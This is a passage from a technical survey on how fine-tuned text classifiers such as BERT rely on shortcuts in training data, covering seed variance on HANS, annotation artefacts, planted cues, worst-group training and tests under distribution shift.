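The test cases for different groups are identical except for the group's name. The classifier trained on fewer tweets was 34.9% accurate on cases about women and 69% to 74% accurate on cases about the other six groups. The one trained on more tweets was least accurate on cases about disabled people, at 37.1%. Both classifiers have the same architecture, so Röttger and colleagues take such differences as a sign that training data matters.

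### One hundred classifiers from one encoder

Two classifiers fine-tuned on the same data can differ, because fine-tuning also depends on the random seed. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary MNLI pairs and on HANS pairs where the rules of thumb give the wrong answer.

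| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| – conjunction | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| – passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

These classifiers are hard to tell apart on the ordinary test. On average, two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of its sentence pairs, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs. On HANS, some almost always mislabel pairs in which the subject and object are swapped, while others get most of these pairs right. The BERT in the original HANS study scored 0% on swaps, but it might have scored 60% with another seed.

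This is an example of underspecification: many classifiers fit the training data and the ordinary test equally well, and neither favours the ones that would do better on other data. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that training is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. Sorting the 100 classifiers by their scores on the overlap pairs gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by whether a path of low loss connects their weights, so the better and worse classifiers lie in separate basins.

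Seeds also matter when comparing models. Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to recognise duplicate questions, with accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3%. On pairs of questions that differed only in whether they asked about someone's life "before becoming" or "after becoming" an agent, BERT failed every time and RoBERTa never did. RoBERTa's better pre-training could explain this, but Ribeiro and colleagues report only one result per model, and a gap like this could also arise between two seeds of the same model. The same caution applies to the two hate-speech classifiers.

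Differences between training runs on an ordinary test set are often noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on a small paraphrase dataset. BERT-base's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar texts, so most of the spread came from which texts happened to be in the test set. The 15% of BERT-base runs that did best on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so picking the best of many runs gained almost nothing. For BERT-large, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in quality.

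### Pre-training seeds

All 100 classifiers started from the same encoder, so the spread in their results doesn't include the effect of pre-training. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if pre-training were also repeated, but few researchers can afford to check this.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (*The MultiBERTs*, 2021) released 25 versions of BERT-base, pre-trained with different starting weights and different orders of the training text. They fine-tuned each version five times on every task and averaged the results. On most GLUE tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 versions.

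Repeating both stages makes it possible to separate their effects. Suppose that fine-tuning runs from one encoder have a standard deviation of 10 points on some challenge set. The average of five runs then varies by 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, through fine-tuning alone. If the averages for the 25 encoders have a standard deviation of 9 points, pre-training accounts for about √(9² − 4.5²), or 7.8 points. (These numbers are invented.)

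The test set is a third source of chance. Sellam and colleagues handle it with a procedure they call the Multi-Bootstrap. It draws 25 encoders at random from the 25, with repeats allowed, draws a new test set from the old one in the same way, and computes the average score:

θ* = (1/nₛ) Σⱼ (1/nₓ) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, fⱼ),

where nₛ is the number of encoders, nₓ the number of test texts, and ℓ the score of classifier fⱼ on text xᵢ with label yᵢ. Repeating this many times shows how far the average could move by chance. To test a change such as extra training data, researchers can apply it to every encoder and resample the pairs of scores together, so that differences between encoders largely cancel out. A result that holds up is a finding about BERT's training procedure, whereas a result from one encoder may be peculiar to that copy.

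Sellam and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, which found that models with the same architecture differed substantially on challenge sets, including HANS.

### Why some training runs fail

Some fine-tuning runs of large encoders do no better than always predicting the most common label. Researchers usually blamed small datasets or catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what a network learned before. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, mainly on BERT-large. They saw no such instability in BERT-base.

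Failed runs did forget how to predict missing words, mostly in the upper layers. But their training loss on RTE, a task with two labels, stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss from giving each label a probability of one half. These runs had never learned the new task, so learning it can't have caused the forgetting.

To test the effect of dataset size, Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and trained with 25 random seeds on each. With the usual three passes over the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many updates as on the full dataset, only one run failed. The extra failures therefore came from training for fewer updates.

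The failed runs had vanishing gradients: the derivatives became tiny in the lower layers, so those layers hardly learned. The remedy is partly a detail of the Adam optimiser that Devlin and colleagues had left out. Adam normally multiplies the learning rate α at update t by a correction:

αₜ = α · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ).

With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the multiplier is 0.32 at the first update, 0.15 at the tenth, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. Without the correction, the early steps are several times too large. Restoring the correction, alongside the usual gradual increase in the learning rate, made training more stable. So did training longer with a smaller learning rate.

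This remedy is unlikely to remove the spread on HANS, because all 100 classifiers were BERT-base models that had learned MNLI. Mosbach and colleagues also found that runs with almost the same training loss could differ noticeably in accuracy on new texts, so failed optimisation does not explain all the variation.

### Missing syntax or a missed connection

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) describes two possible explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, pre-training never taught BERT the necessary syntax. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, the encoder represents the syntax, as probing results suggest, but fine-tuning on MNLI gives the classifier too little reason to use it. If only the connection is missing, a few training examples of one construction should be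 enough and should also help with other constructions, whereas if the syntax is missing, each construction would need many examples of its own.

The 100 classifiers all started from the same encoder, yet they scored from 0% to 66% on swapped subjects and objects. This is some evidence that the low scorers didn't fail because the encoder couldn't distinguish subjects from objects, although the high scorers may have learned the distinction from MNLI or used a simpler cue.

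Min and colleagues took hypotheses from MNLI and swapped their subjects and objects. They turned "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into the new hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair as not entailed. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the hundreds of thousands in MNLI and trained BERT with 15 seeds for each amount.

Adding 1,215 pairs raised mean accuracy on the overlap pairs where the rule is wrong from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Accuracy on pairs with swapped subjects and objects reached 100%, even with 405 added pairs. Accuracy also rose on constructions that were not in the added data, from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% for relative clauses. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words did not help. These results favour the missed-connection explanation, except for passives. Accuracy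 on passives reached only 13%, and adding passive examples instead left it at 1%. Min and colleagues think that BERT may lack the syntax needed for passives.

However, a simple rule about word order could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose the classifier learned to answer "entailment" only if the hypothesis keeps the premise's words in their original order. It would be right on swaps, prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, because the non-entailed hypotheses in these groups all reorder the premise. It would be wrong on passives, because "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers" have the same order. It would also get some entailed pairs wrong, and accuracy on entailed overlap pairs did fall after the extra training.

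The rule can't explain everything, because accuracy also rose from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the words stay in the same order. The best test of the rule would be pairs in which the second sentence reorders words from the first but still follows from it, such as "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" and "The judges saw the athlete". All 100 classifiers trained on plain MNLI scored at least 94% on these pairs, so the better ones were not simply rejecting every change of order.

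Extra examples can also teach a model a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT scored about 100% on all six groups. When they left out the entailed passives but kept the non-entailed ones, accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, apparently because BERT had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

### What templates cannot show

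A classifier's failure rate on a challenge set does not measure its error rate in use. BERT failed on 74% of the sentences with a remark between the negation and the word it negates, but few people insert a remark such as "given it's a Tuesday" there when they write a complaint. To estimate the harm, a developer would need to know how often such sentences occur in the texts the classifier will receive.

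Template sentences are also short and alike. The cases in HateCheck average about nine words, and 1,000 HANS pairs from one template are closer to one piece of evidence than to 1,000. Invariance tests on real tweets partly avoid this problem. Natural-sounding text is easier to achieve than variety. Five people judged each HateCheck case, and only 23 cases seemed unrealistic to any of them.

Good scores on a challenge set are weaker evidence than bad ones. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a particular weakness is absent. A good score is even weaker evidence if the developers trained the model on similar examples. The BERT trained on HANS-like pairs was also tested on an outside set of comparisons, such as whether a cat being nastier than a dog implies that the dog is nastier than the cat. With that training, its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to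 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

A test set's coverage depends on what its designers can label with confidence. HateCheck leaves out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and anything that depends on an earlier message. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, drops HateCheck's tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

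These experiments used classifiers built on encoders from 2018 and 2019. ModernBERT and its successors were pretrained on far more text and may represent passives better. But fine-tuning them on MNLI would still give them about eight pairs that support the overlap rule for each one that contradicts it. A fair comparison with BERT would require fine-tuning each encoder with several seeds, because a single BERT run can score anywhere from 5% to 55% on the overlap pairs.

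## Shortcuts in the training data

Classifiers learn shortcuts from their training data, so researchers also look for shortcuts in the data. They can hide the part of the input that should determine the label and test whether a classifier still predicts the label correctly. They can also add a cue of known strength and measure how much the classifier relies on it.

### Labels that leak from half the input

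Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the inference datasets SNLI and MNLI. Given a premise, they wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, the false sentence was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. But it scored 67% on SNLI and 52% to 54% on MNLI's two test sets.

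The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote contradictions by negating something, so "nobody", "no" and "never" are signs of that label. For entailments they replaced details with general words such as "animal", and for neutral sentences they added a purpose or a cause. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. The instructions may have encouraged some of them. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment.

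Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a recurrent network. It beat the most common label on six of them. On one, which asks about properties such as whether a participant was aware of an event, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which had the premises, scored 80.6%. Some of this success could be legitimate background knowledge, since a judge is usually aware of a dismissal whatever the premise says. To find words that give the label away, Poliak and colleagues computed

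p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of hypotheses containing word w that have label l.

A classifier given both sentences may not depend on a leak in the data, so Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three networks from before BERT scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But a network that used only the same cues would score close to zero on the hard part, so the 72.7% score also means that the network got a lot of information from the premise. Some hard examples may be ambiguous or mislabelled, which would widen the gap for any classifier.

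Artefacts are difficult to remove once the data has been collected. If developers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word then predicts the other two labels. New ways of collecting data haven't clearly solved the problem. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tried other instructions and got lower hypothesis-only scores, but warns that the new data may just be of lower quality. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't help, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). Its hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on model-written data. Those trained on one language model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' writing may share patterns, as the crowd workers' did.

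### An argument test that BERT passed without the argument

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a classifier gets a claim and a reason, and picks which of two warrants, or assumptions, links the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

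Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large on 1,210 training examples from an argument comprehension task, using 20 random seeds, in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. The best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. The median was 71%, and five runs failed to learn the task.

They then looked for words that predict the answer. A word's coverage is the share of examples in which it occurs in only one of the two warrants, and its productivity is the share of those examples in which that warrant is the right one. Over the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%, but its productivity on the test set is only 52%. Choosing the warrant with "not" when only one contains it, and guessing otherwise, would score about 51.5% on the test set, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

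When Niven and Kao gave BERT only the warrants, its best run still scored 71%. Adding the reasons raised the best score by four points, and adding the claims raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to account for the full 77%. This sum is weak evidence because each figure comes from the best of several runs, and the median score fell when they added either part. A high score from warrants alone could also reflect plausibility, since most people would choose "it is bad to get wet" over "it is good to get wet" without hearing the argument.

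Their balanced test set addresses both explanations. For every example, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. A classifier that picks the same warrant in both versions, for whatever reason, gets exactly one of them right. BERT's best run scored 53% and its mean was 50%, so it had not learned to connect the warrant with the claim.

This finding concerns what BERT learned from the original data, on which it could do well without making that connection. (According to the paper's text, BERT was trained on those data, although a table caption mentions adversarial training data.) Niven and Kao note that BERT did better than chance after training on negated examples, but attribute this to further cues. Results can be better on other tasks. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT uses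 relevant knowledge to answer commonsense questions, and that its accuracy is higher when that knowledge is present.

### Planting "honestly"

Cues that occur naturally in training data are mixed with real evidence, so it is hard to tell how much a classifier depends on the cues. Bastings and colleagues planted tokens to test explanations, and Zhou, Tang and colleagues planted cues to test classifiers (*Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, 2024).

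Researchers removed the word "honestly" from a set of Yelp reviews, then added it to the start of a randomly chosen sentence in some of them. The probability of adding it was 0% for one-star reviews, 25% for two stars, 50% for three, 75% for four and 100% for five, multiplied by a strength λ. The ordinary test set has the same pattern. The anti-test set reverses the probabilities, so every one-star review contains "honestly" and no five-star review does.

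They did the same with GoEmotions comments that express one of four states, using probabilities of 0% for neutral, 33% for amusement, 67% for joy and 100% for excitement. The table gives the accuracy of BERT-base in per cent. λ varies only in the training data, and both test sets use λ = 1.

| λ in training | Yelp, ordinary test | Yelp, anti-test | GoEmotions, ordinary test | GoEmotions, anti-test |
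|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 63.4 | 36.4 | 91.4 | 20.3 |
| 0.8 | 62.8 | 54.2 | 80.2 | 49.3 |
| 0.6 | 61.4 | 58.6 | 86.5 | 81.0 |

The large drops in the first row come from the strongest setting, in which the cue tracks the rating most closely. Even there, BERT doesn't rely on the cue alone. A program that did, predicting five stars for reviews containing "honestly" and one star for all others, would score 40% on the ordinary Yelp test and 0% on the anti-test.

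Weakening the cue helps a great deal. The word's average SHAP score for the five-star label fell from 1.58 to 0.53. Whatever λ is, 40% of the training reviews with "honestly" have five stars and none has one star. But among the reviews without the word, the share with five stars rises from zero at λ = 1 to about 7% at λ = 0.8. These few exceptions may be enough to make BERT rely on better evidence.

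The anti-test is also harsher than most real changes, because a cue is more likely to disappear than to reverse. On unmodified Yelp reviews, the classifier trained at λ = 1 scored 54.0%, and the one trained at λ = 0.6 scored 61.0%. On unmodified GoEmotions comments, the classifier trained at λ = 1 still scored 88.8%. Its drop to 20.3% on the anti-test probably comes mostly from neutral comments, which never contained "honestly" in training but always do in the anti-test.

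### Style, concepts and other models

Zhou and colleagues tested subtler cues with the same probabilities. One cue was any of 15 expressions similar to "honestly". Another was a sentence giving the writer's location, which was a country for high ratings and a city for low ones. For the style cues, a language model rewrote the texts in formal or casual English, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

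The datasets for the concept cues consisted of beer reviews rated for palate, or how the beer feels in the mouth. In one version, a review's palate rating determined how likely it was to come with a passage about aroma instead of appearance. In the other, every review came with a passage about aroma whose rating matched its palate rating.

The table compares BERT with Llama 3 8B, a generative model that was also fine-tuned, and with A2R and CR, two methods designed to resist shortcuts. Both methods select the part of the text that should justify the label and classify only that part. Each cell gives accuracy on the ordinary test, then on the anti-test, at λ = 1.

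| Dataset and cue | BERT | Llama 3 8B | A2R | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, "honestly" | 63.4 / 36.4 | 72.6 / 67.0 | 53.3 / 43.6 | 55.5 / 44.8 |
| Yelp, similar expressions | 63.5 / 44.8 | 70.2 / 69.1 | 50.7 / 45.7 | 54.5 / 46.2 |
| Yelp, country or city | 65.0 / 38.1 | 71.3 / 69.2 | 50.5 / 50.1 | 56.6 / 48.0 |
| Yelp, formal or casual | 60.8 / 41.5 | 69.5 / 61.0 | 51.0 / 21.2 | 53.6 / 47.8 |
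| Yelp, author's style | 60.4 / 33.3 | 65.5 / 55.6 | 48.7 / 16.1 | 49.6 / 40.6 |
| GoEmotions, "honestly" | 91.4 / 20.3 | 83.9 / 49.3 | 69.0 / 50.2 | 69.3 / 41.6 |
| GoEmotions, similar expressions | 91.0 / 50.2 | 88.1 / 61.1 | 66.5 / 43.4 | 73.0 / 56.8 |
| GoEmotions, country or city | 91.5 / 33.7 | 88.1 / 87.3 | 64.1 / 63.2 | 80.2 / 55.7 |
| GoEmotions, formal or casual | 89.1 / 30.2 | 88.4 / 45.2 | 67.5 / 25.9 | 74.5 / 64.1 |
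| GoEmotions, author's style | 73.7 / 18.7 | 74.8 / 17.6 | 59.6 / 7.7 | 73.5 / 54.7 |
| Beer, aroma or appearance | 78.8 / 66.4 | 78.9 / 77.0 | 68.9 / 53.4 | 68.6 / 65.7 |
| Beer, matching aroma rating | 91.2 / 69.5 | 77.9 / 50.1 | 78.9 / 62.0 | 78.6 / 68.2 |

The country and city names in the test sets never occurred in the fine-tuning data, so BERT must have learned the general difference between countries and cities. It could do this only with knowledge from pre-training, which suggests that a better encoder can make a shortcut easier to use.

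Llama 3 was barely affected by the country or city but was as vulnerable as BERT to the author's style in GoEmotions. Larger models were not reliably safer. The worst Llama result is for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Yelp with "honestly", where the score fell from 72.7% to 16.9%, but this is probably an error. The same model scored 17.6% on the unmodified reviews, which make up about half of the ordinary test set, so even a perfect score on the other half could not have brought its total to 72.7%.

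A2R selects whole sentences, which works when the cue has its own sentence, as the country and city names do, but not when the cue is a style that runs through every sentence. CR lost less accuracy than BERT for every cue and was more accurate on ten of the twelve anti-tests. It was less accurate than BERT on most ordinary tests, though part of BERT's advantage there comes from the cue itself.

### Which feature wins

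When two features both fit the training data, the labels can't determine which one the classifier will use. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that the choice depends on how easily each feature can be extracted and how much evidence distinguishes the two.

They call the feature that always gives the right label the target, t, and its rival the spurious feature, s. The evidence against s comes from training examples in which s occurs without t. In MNLI, these include the non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, the kind that HANS tests. They measure extractability with minimum description length probing, in which features that are easier to extract take fewer bits. Their main measure is the ratio

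MDL(s) / MDL(t),

which is high when the target is relatively easy to extract.

In a first experiment, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers and could use the presence of the number 2 as a shortcut. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples contained a 2 but no 1. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, it kept making errors even when many training examples contradicted the shortcut.

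They then fine-tuned BERT and other models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature was whether "ever" appears in a place where a negation permits it, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned." The rival feature was whether the sentence contains a negation at all, which is also true of the ungrammatical "The student who was not wrong ever resigned." For each pair, they found the smallest share of such counterexamples in the training data that brought the classifier's F1 above 0.99. For BERT, this share had a rank correlation of −0.82 with the ratio, so relatively easy targets needed fewer counterexamples. With the easiest targets, models used the target feature even without counterexamples in the training data.

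The measures overlap somewhat. To estimate the target's description length, Lovering and colleagues trained a classifier to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. The counterexamples teach the same distinction, so some correlation was to be expected. They also point out that they haven't shown that extractability is the cause.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how the preference between grammatical and surface features changes with the amount of pre-training data. They pre-trained twelve RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words and also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical feature) and contained "the" (the surface feature). Sentences with label 0 had neither. Each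 test sentence had only one of the two features. The score is the correlation between the classifier's predictions and the grammatical feature, so 1 means that the classifier always followed the grammatical feature and −1 means that it always followed the surface feature.

Most of the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that fit, but those trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. Warstadt and colleagues left such failures out of the comparison. When a surface feature and a grammatical feature both fit, models trained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base tended to use the grammatical one, and it still used the surface feature much of the time. The results also depended on which surface feature was available, as the models seldom used sentence length but relied heavily on capitalisation.

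Models with more pre-training needed fewer counterexamples to switch from the surface feature to grammar. Those pre-trained on 1 billion words switched when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data contradicted the surface feature. Those pre-trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pre-trained on 1 million never fully switched.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammar long before they learn to prefer it. Lovering and colleagues' account suggests another possibility, that a feature can keep getting easier to extract after a classifier can already learn it perfectly. Measuring description lengths in the same RoBERTa models would test this. The evidence for the jump between 1 billion and 30 billion words also comes from a single model, which was trained on more varied text.

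Generative models also favor some features over others. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), an early GPT-3 model given ambiguous examples in its prompt tended to rely on word overlap, while an instruction-tuned version tended to rely on entailment.

### Worst-group training

If developers know the shortcut, they can divide the training texts into groups by label and cue. For inference, three labels and the presence or absence of a negation give six groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a small group such as entailed hypotheses with a negation. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019 to minimise the loss of the worst group instead:

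min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The method is known as group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

The training program gives each group a weight q_g, starting with equal weights. After computing the losses on a batch, it multiplies each weight by exp(η L_g), where η sets the speed, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network using the weighted losses. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.5. With η = 1, their weights change from 0.50 each to 0.21 and 0.79. (In practice η is much smaller, so the weights move gradually.)

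Sagawa and colleagues reported gains of 10 to 40 percentage points in worst-group accuracy on one inference task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. Besides the weighting, they had to regularise more strongly or stop training early, because a large network can memorise the few examples in a rare group, which brings the training loss on those examples close to zero without improving accuracy on new ones.

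The method needs a group label for every training text. A program can find negations, but in toxicity datasets such as CivilComments, the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions, and people may have to annotate those by hand.

### Retraining only the last layer

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed a method in 2022 that needs less computation. Developers fine-tune the classifier as usual, then freeze the encoder. They compute its final vectors for a held-out set with the same number of texts from each group, discard the classification head and train a new one on these vectors. The method matched or beat more complicated ones on standard benchmarks, and it needs group labels only for the held-out set. It depends on fine-tuning having left the right feature in the final vectors, even if the old head gave that feature too little weight.

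Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) does not use group labels. It fine-tunes BERT until the model overfits, runs the model on a separate set of texts, and gives more weight to the texts the model handles badly. These should mostly be texts that contradict the shortcut. AFR then retrains the model's last layer on the weighted texts.

Zhou and colleagues found that AFR helped little with the planted cues. When the cue was "honestly", AFR scored 36.9% on the Yelp anti-test and 20.8% on the GoEmotions anti-test, both within a point of ordinary BERT. It did much worse than BERT with similar expressions in GoEmotions (25.5% against 50.2%) and better with countries and cities (47.7% against 33.7%). Its accuracy dropped less than BERT's in six of the twelve comparisons.

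The test's design may explain part of this. At λ = 1, the data contain no one-star reviews with "honestly" and no five-star reviews without it, so no reweighting can give those groups more influence. The same limit would apply to worst-group training and ordinary last-layer retraining, so developers would have to collect or write the missing examples first.

### Training alongside a biased model

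Product-of-experts training requires no group labels, but developers must know which part of the input contains the shortcut. For inference, they train a hypothesis-only model and multiply its probabilities by those of the main classifier during training:

p(y) ∝ p_main(y) · p_hypothesis(y).

The loss is calculated from the two models' combined prediction. Suppose the hypothesis-only model gives the right label a probability of 90% and the main classifier gives each of the three labels one third. The combined probability of the right label is 90%, so the loss is 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main classifier alone, and the main classifier learns little from this example. It learns more from examples whose label is hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. After training, developers discard the hypothesis-only model.

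*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applied the method to SNLI. Its hypothesis-only model was most confident about contradictions, for which the strongest cues were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Removing the product-of-experts step lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 points. The paper attributes the benefit to less reliance on artefacts, but a difference this small is weak evidence, and models can use the same artefacts to score well on SNLI's ordinary test set. Accuracy on Gururangan and colleagues' hard examples would be a more direct test.

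## Tests on data from other sources, groups and times

A shortcut does little harm if new texts contain the same cue in the same proportions. But in use, a classifier receives texts that differ from its training data in many ways at once. Researchers measure the effect of these differences by testing the classifier on another dataset.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the five-star classifier on restaurant reviews from one website. A change of source means texts from elsewhere, such as film reviews or tweets, which differ in vocabulary and length. A change of population means a different mix of writers or subjects on the same website, for instance after it becomes popular with tourists. A change of time means later reviews, which mention new dishes and apps and use new slang. A change of label meaning means the same stars stand for different opinions. If another website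 tells its users to give three stars to any meal that met their expectations, "The food was good" might come with three stars instead of four.

The probability of seeing text x with label y is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The first three changes are mostly covariate shift, meaning a change in p(x). A change in what the labels mean affects p(y | x) and is called concept shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that concept shift may require a model to relearn the task, for example through fine-tuning on new examples. These changes can overlap. For example, slang can turn an insult into praise over time.

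A classifier's overall accuracy can fall when the mix of groups in the data changes, even if its accuracy on every group stays the same. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describes data as a mixture of groups, where group d has share q_d. If the classifier's accuracy on group d is A_d, its overall accuracy is Σ q_d A_d. Suppose it is right on 95% of reviews about food and 60% of reviews about delivery. Its overall accuracy is 93% when delivery reviews make up 5% of the data, but 78% when they make up half.

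### How the choice of test data can decide the result

Researchers build a shift benchmark by picking one dataset for training and others with the same labels for testing. The simplest measure is the classifier's accuracy on new texts from the training source minus its accuracy on the other datasets. This difference also depends on how hard each test set is, so Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test set fixed and comparing the classifier with one trained on texts like those in the test set.

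They fine-tuned BERT-base to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews in four product categories. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on clothing reviews, but a BERT-base trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0%. The real loss on clothing was therefore nearly eight points. On pet supplies, the model scored 1.4 points higher than on its original categories but 2 points lower than a model trained on pet supplies. The drawback of comparing with a model trained on the new source is that it requires many labelled texts from that source.

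Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop in performance, so *WILDS* can't be used to estimate how common large drops are. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) selected for difficulty more directly when they built the BOSS benchmark in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They fine-tuned T5-large, an encoder-decoder model, on Amazon reviews with three labels, then tested it on six other sentiment datasets and favoured those on which it did worst. The model scored 90.9% on Amazon itself.

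| Test set | Texts | Similarity to Amazon (0–100) | Accuracy (%) | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 | No |
| IMDb | Long film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 | No |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 49.2 | 89.3 | No |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 | Yes |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be hard | 57.3 | 47.4 | Yes |

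The model averages 57.5% on the three datasets in BOSS and 92.5% on the three left out. Part of the difference is due to DSC and IMDb having no neutral texts. Yuan and colleagues had a good reason for choosing hard datasets, since an easy benchmark soon stops distinguishing between models. But developers can't use BOSS to estimate how much accuracy they should expect to lose on new texts.

The similarity scores, which compare the average sentence vectors of two datasets, don't predict the losses in accuracy well. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than IMDb is, yet accuracy on it is 45 points lower. DynaSent deliberately collects sentences that were difficult for existing models, so the low score reflects that difficulty as well as the change of source.

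### Pre-trained encoders and older models

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT and related models lose less accuracy than older models when the test data differs from the training data. They compared thirteen models on seven datasets. The older models included a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and networks built on fixed word vectors.

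One of their tests used short excerpts from professional critics' film reviews (SST-2) and full-length film reviews by ordinary viewers (IMDb). They trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on both, so classifiers trained on different data can be compared on the same test set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | IMDb test, trained on IMDb | IMDb test, trained on SST-2 | SST-2 test, trained on SST-2 | SST-2 test, trained on IMDb |
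|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9 | 73.9 | 80.6 | 78.3 |
| Convolutional network | 91.0 | 81.0 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Recurrent network | 89.9 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 63.7 |
| BERT-base | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| BERT-large | 92.9 | 88.3 | 93.6 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.3 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

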